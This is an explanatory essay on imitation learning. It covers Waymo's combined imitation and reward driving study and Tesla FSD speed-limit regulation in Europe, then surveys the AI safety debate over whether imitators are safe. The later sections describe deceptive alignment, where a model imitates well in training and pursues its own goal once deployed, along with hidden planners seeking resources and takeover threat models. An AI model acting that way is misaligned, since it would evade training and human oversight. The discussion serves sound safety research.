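Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published an early test of whether rewards could make up for the weaknesses of copied driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a simulator. In simplified form, the policy maximised

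$$\text{expected reward} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \ln \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid o)$$

where the second term is the behavioural cloning objective and λ sets its weight. The reward penalised collisions and leaving the road.

The imitation and reward terms suit different situations. Imitation works well for ordinary driving because the recordings contain plenty of it, and designers don't have to specify what smooth, natural driving is. Near-crashes are rare in the recordings, so the reward trains the policy to avoid collisions even when it has no example to copy. Lu and colleagues grouped their test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, while the combined method reduced failures by more than 38% in the hardest group.

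This reward wouldn't penalize a rolling stop at an empty junction, because the car neither hits anything nor leaves the road. The habit would probably remain, like the tap on the kettle lid, unless a designer added a separate penalty for it.

Later work has dropped the human recordings altogether. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy by letting simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. It outperformed earlier methods in scenarios recorded from real traffic, although it had never trained on human driving. A policy trained this way can't inherit habits from human drivers, but its designers have to put everything they care about into the reward or the simulator.

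Waymo's cars have also broken traffic rules. US regulators opened investigations after the cars failed to slow down fully or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The 2022 experiment doesn't explain those incidents, because it tested a research policy in a simulator, not the system that drives Waymo's robotaxis.

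### Whether a car should keep up with traffic

Tesla argues that a car that drives much more slowly than everyone else creates its own risk. Many drivers would agree. A Tesla driver wrote in Electrek (2026) that "nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" while other cars do 60, but he also complained that Tesla had replaced his chosen margin over the limit with preset driving styles.

Some old evidence supports this view. In 1964, David Solomon found that cars on rural American highways crashed more often if they were travelling much faster or much slower than average. Later researchers pointed out that many of the slow cars were turning or about to turn, which is dangerous for other reasons. In a 1997 study of roads with a 60 km/h limit in Adelaide, Craig Kloeden and colleagues found no clear increase in risk for slower cars, while the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with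 every 5 km/h above the limit. On those figures, keeping up with traffic at 70 km/h would be about four times as risky as driving at 60.

Detected limits can also be wrong. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says that FSD's contextual speed setting adapts to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Using other cars as evidence about the limit makes sense in these cases. If a camera misreads 80 as 30 and every other car is doing 80, the camera is probably wrong. But when a sign clearly shows 50, the speed of other traffic doesn't justify doing 60.

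FSD in Europe also has a "Speed Offset" function that lets the car exceed the speed limit. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*, Tesla defends the function by saying that the driver is ultimately in control and can take over. An Estonian official gave a similar reason for approving FSD despite concerns about speeding. Under this argument it is at least clear who is responsible, but the speed is no safer, and the argument wouldn't apply to a driverless robotaxi.

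In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, asked the EU to reject both functions. Sweden, Finland and Norway have also raised concerns. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's request to reduce how far FSD can exceed speed limits in Europe, from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers FSD's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. The energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed, so the old margin allowed 125% more energy than driving at the limit, and the new one allows 21% more.

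The cap doesn't depend on how other people drive, so it limits how far the car can follow local custom. Like the seven conditions for the rolling stop, it is a rule that engineers wrote and regulators can check. EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

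## Whether a faithful copy of human behaviour is safe

A car that copied human drivers perfectly would roll through stop signs, but it wouldn't try to take over the world. Some AI safety researchers think this makes imitation one of the safer ways to build very capable machines. Others think a copy could go wrong in far worse ways than a rolling stop, or that developers won't be content with a copy. The debate often merges three questions:

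- *Accuracy*: does the copy do what the people would have done?
- *Conduct*: do the people behave well?
- *Scale*: would their behaviour still be acceptable if it ran faster, in many copies or with powers that no person has?

A tea-making robot can be unsafe because it makes errors in copying a careful person or because the person it copies is careless. Even perfect copies of a careful person could cause problems in large numbers. For example, a million robots switching on their kettles at seven in the morning could strain the electricity supply.

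### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they had it. A machine that took control and let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one. They therefore want anyone who predicts a catastrophe to justify every step that would lead to it.

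They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to be as competent as possible, whether or not a person would have acted that way. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term, without applying the same rules to imitators.

This argument is mainly about accuracy, and it assumes that an advanced imitator will copy people well. Its only premise about people's conduct is that they don't wipe out humanity, so it is consistent with a robot that steals or hits children. The argument is weakest on scale. Some rulers have wanted far more power than they got, and nobody has ever had the means to control everyone, so history can't show what people would do with those means.

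Cohen and Hutter's partial answer is that people don't know how to take over the world, so an imitator of people has no such plan to copy. Making an imitator more capable should make it a more exact copy of someone with ordinary abilities, whereas a more capable person would be better at getting whatever she wanted.

### Planners hidden inside the copy

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which describe some part of the imitator that plans for itself and takes control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised two of them. In 2008 he argued that good prediction requires decisions about what to think about, so a strong predictor may contain a part whose goal is accurate prediction. That part could predict best by first seizing all the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever affected a calculation that ends when the prediction is complete.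 A model in which its choices affect only that calculation is simpler than one that includes the outside world, and it fits everything that has happened so far. The part would therefore have no reason to look for ways to affect the world.

Yudkowsky later objected that a machine must be able to plan in order to simulate a person who plans. Cohen and Hutter accept this but say the machine only needs to plan as humans do, fairly well and a bit lazily. They add that a planning routine only outputs a plan, which has no effect unless something else carries it out. This second reply is less reassuring about a robot, because its motors carry out what its policy outputs. But if the policy is accurate, the motors carry out the plan the person would have followed.

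The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a language model that treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and then continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to achieve one, so a copy of the author wouldn't know either. Their argument holds for world domination but not for smaller crimes, because many authors do know how to break a window. A robot that continued a story about a burglar could do real damage.

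Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises an unusual objection. A predictor that considers many explanations of its data might give substantial weight to the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating the data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation must specify the beings in addition to everything a direct explanation specifies, so a predictor that gives more weight to simpler explanations should give it little. Christiano himself considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will end up building.

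The most influential objection in AI safety research is *deceptive alignment*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network might contain an agent with its own goal, which imitates people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal once developers deploy the network. Cohen and Hutter reply that such an agent would need to believe it will still exist after the next training update, and imitation doesn't require that belief. They also argue that the agent would contribute nothing during training except to approve the output of whichever part of the network does the imitating, so training should gradually turn the agent's weights to a more useful purpose.

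They concede that the second reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. The first reply is stronger for a network trained on kitchen video than for one trained on text, because web text includes many explanations of how developers train and deploy AI systems. A language model has to learn those facts to predict that text, though this doesn't settle whether any part of the model would apply them to itself.

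### A copy that plans further ahead

The remaining objection applies even if the copy is only slightly wrong. David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that a network trained to predict people's decisions may learn to plan, because people plan, but probably won't plan exactly as they do. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the network learns to plan as she does but without that limit.

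Suppose that the tea-maker values a cup of tea one second from now at 0.9999 of a cup now, and that her copy values tea equally at any time. At the end of the three-minute clip, a cup is worth

$$0.9999^{180} \approx 0.98$$

to her and 1 to the copy, so the two would act almost identically. A day later, it is worth

$$0.9999^{86{,}400} \approx 0.0002$$

to her and still 1 to the copy. She makes one cup and stops thinking about tea. The copy might buy every box in the shop and then start to worry about the supply.

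Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this argument in which the network learns to achieve a goal as well as possible instead of as a human would. They say that a machine clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect planning. Even people who try very hard, such as those who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, don't first take over the world to make sure they succeed.

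How well this reply works depends on the recordings. If they include people's shopping, they show that people don't hoard tea, and training would correct the copy. If they include only three-minute clips of tea-making, both versions of the planner fit them, and the copy has learned a rule that fits the demonstrations for the wrong reason.

When Krueger first published the argument, one reader replied that a violent takeover would be easy to distinguish from anything the imitated person would do. Krueger answered that he didn't expect developers to achieve indistinguishable imitation in time, and that he was worried about the imperfect systems they would build instead. He also said he was unsure how much the problem mattered. Krueger, Cohen and Hutter could all be right, since they are discussing imitators of different quality. But an imitator that copies people poorly is usually bad at planning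 too. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to plan very well and copy badly, which seems more likely if developers train it further with rewards.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can start with no knowledge of the demonstrator. Under certain assumptions, disasters that are unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator does, because it asks her to act whenever its predictions of her behaviour disagree with each other. Unlike most theory about imitation, the paper doesn't assume that the world restarts after each attempt, so it allows for mistakes that can't be undone.

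The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a weight for each. After every action it sees her take, it gives more weight to the models that predicted the action well. It then considers only the leading models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{leading models}} \pi'(a)$$

These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose two models are the leading candidates and the water has nearly boiled.

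| | Pour now | Wait | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If any leading model of the demonstrator gives an action zero probability, the imitator won't take that action unless the demonstrator chooses it herself. So as long as the true model of her is among the leading ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than she would.

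A number α controls how many models count as leaders. A model stays in the lead if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models that are at least as likely. If the true model starts with weight w, the probability that it always stays in the lead is at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

so with w at one in 1,000 and α at one in 100,000, the figure is 99%. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but it also asks more questions because it listens to more models.

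Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's questions to the demonstrator become rarer over time. They also prove that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is limited. This limit applies however bad the event is, whereas earlier theory assumed that losses were bounded.

An imagined travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients illustrates the method. Some clients want a Michelin star every time, others only on some nights, and a client who gets the wrong mixture quits. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help in roughly 4% of those.

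The guarantees themselves are much weaker than this result. The theorem about questions limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over the imitator's whole life, to

$$\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With the travel agent's 17 possible outputs, an α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. An imitator that asked at every one of the 32,768 steps would reach a sum of only 32,768, so in this example the theorem rules out nothing. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

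The theorems also assume that one of the models on the list is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person never matches the person perfectly. The developer has to choose α without knowing w. The result about unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This condition fails if, for example, someone hands a cup to a person but backs away from a robot.

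Despite these limits, this approach addresses accuracy more usefully than assuming that a good imitator will be accurate, because it specifies what the machine should do when it may be inaccurate. It doesn't address conduct, since a successful imitator also picks up the demonstrator's bad habits. It also requires the demonstrator to stay available, which rules out learning from old web video.

### When the copy can't do what the person did

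In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano explains why developers can't rely on a copy to do only what a person would do, and shouldn't always want it to, even though this is the great attraction of copying. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does.

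If the robot fails in a share p of its attempts and stacks slowly in the rest, the probability that it does the same thing as the person on a given attempt is

$$0.05 \times p$$

because she never stacks slowly. The best copy by this measure has p = 1, so it knocks the blocks over every time. A judge who had to tell the two apart would catch the robot whenever it stacked slowly, so a robot trained to fool the judge would learn to fail as well. What the user wants is a slow, successful stack, which the person never demonstrated.

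Ordinary behavioural cloning doesn't select failure in this way, because it copies one action at a time without predicting how the attempt will end. A clone would probably try to stack at the person's speed and knock the pile over by accident. The person could instead demonstrate by operating the robot's arm, which would force her to stack at its speed. But she may still react faster than the robot, and then it couldn't reproduce some of her successes.

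Christiano suggests having the robot maximise something, such as an inferred reward or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A robot aiming for a finished stack would take its ten seconds and succeed. He calls this approach sensible but is also interested in avoiding the problems that maximisation brings. His argument implies that when a perfect copy is impossible, the closest copy can be worse than a looser one.

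### Learning what people want without acting like them

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that use human behaviour as evidence of what people want, and then try to provide it, rather than copying the behaviour. He compares this to the way a criminologist studies criminals without becoming one. Suppose, for example, that an official demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. A machine that imitated him would learn to take bribes, whereas Russell's would learn that he badly wants his children to do well, and would look for ways to help that don't harm anybody else.

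The distinction also applies to what a person wants. A robot that learns that the tea-maker likes tea should make her some, but it shouldn't start wanting tea itself.

Russell's position deals with conduct more directly than the others in this debate, since it allows a machine to learn from people who behave badly. But the machine has to work out the goal correctly, and behaviour usually fits many goals. The official's bribes, for example, also fit a simple love of money. Russell's machine is also a planner that pursues an objective, and Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planners the dangerous kind of AI. Russell tries to reduce the danger by keeping the machine unsure of what people want, which gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. Cohen and colleagues' imitator also asks when it is unsure, but its uncertainty is about what the person would do.

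### The same behaviour at a larger scale

A perfect copy preserves how often people make a serious mistake in a given amount of work. It doesn't preserve how much work gets done. Suppose that people in some job cause a disaster once in 10,000 working years. A thousand copies that run at ten times human speed get through

$$1{,}000 \times 10 = 10{,}000$$

working years every year, so they would cause about one disaster a year.

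Ten thousand human employees would make as many mistakes as ten thousand copies of one employee, so the number of mistakes alone doesn't make copies more dangerous than people. But the copies all share the same weaknesses. If the original employee misreads a certain label, every copy misreads it, and no colleague is there to notice. Identical timing can also cause problems. A million people switch on their kettles at slightly different times, but a million copies of one punctual person could switch them on together and demand about two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

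Safety is harder to assess when the machine has powers that the person lacked, because people's good behaviour depends partly on their weaknesses. The tea-maker keeps her fingers away from the steam because it would burn her, and she may be polite to her neighbours partly because she needs their help. A machine that can't be hurt and doesn't need the neighbours might still copy the caution and politeness that suited her situation, since imitation copies behaviour and not the reasons for it. But the recordings don't show what she would have done when facing choices she never had, such as how to use access to a million other kitchens.

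None of the arguments for imitation settles whether it remains safe when many copies act at once. Cohen and colleagues compare one imitator with one demonstrator acting in its place at every step, so their theorem doesn't cover a thousand imitators acting together. Cohen and Hutter's point about human-level plans is reassuring for a single copy, but a large organisation can carry out plans that no member could manage alone, and a large group of copies might be able to do the same.

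### Why developers may not stop at copying

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, largely agrees that imitators are safe but thinks this won't help. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) says AI systems that learn by imitating people aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.) But he expects developers to want machines that can invent whole new sciences and industries, as humanity has done since the Stone Age without anyone to copy, and he argues that imitation can't supply this ability. He therefore expects someone to either modify language models to choose actions by their consequences or invent another kind of AI that does. He expects such a system to pursue its objective by any means available unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

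In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that a network can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. Suppose a network trains on recordings of a program learning an Atari game, from its first random moves to much better play over a million rounds of training. The developer then fixes the network's weights and lets it continue playing. Byrnes thinks the network won't go on to surpass the best play in the recordings, as the program would have. The program improved by repeatedly changing its own weights, and each change built on earlier ones. The network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes without changing any weights.

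He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, and that real networks can imitate a few steps of learning. But he thinks that while a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, it can't imitate how Joe learned it well enough to learn an entirely new field in the same way.

One reader objected that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them later, so it doesn't have to do all of its learning in one pass through the network. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which developers remove all trace of linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it the textbooks. He predicts that the model couldn't develop the subject further, because its own notes would make as little sense to it as the books. He says nobody has run this experiment. Another reader replied that the obstacle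 is the design of today's networks rather than imitation. A third reported that a small network trained to imitate a learning algorithm for 50 rounds of a slot-machine game went on learning successfully until round 100. The algorithm is very simple, but the result suggests that a network can pick up some ways of learning by imitation, and that the dispute is over how far this ability extends.

The successes of current language models can't easily settle the matter, because developers also train those models by reinforcement learning. In *My AGI safety research*, posted on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeats that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

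Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on any flaw in the copy, so better answers about accuracy, conduct or scale wouldn't address it. In the most relevant reply, a reader suggested that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even after developers train it further. Byrnes thinks the influence of the human data would fade as the system kept learning for itself. A KL penalty could slow this, but developers who want discoveries that no person has made will have a reason to weaken the penalty, as OpenAI did with its Minecraft agent.
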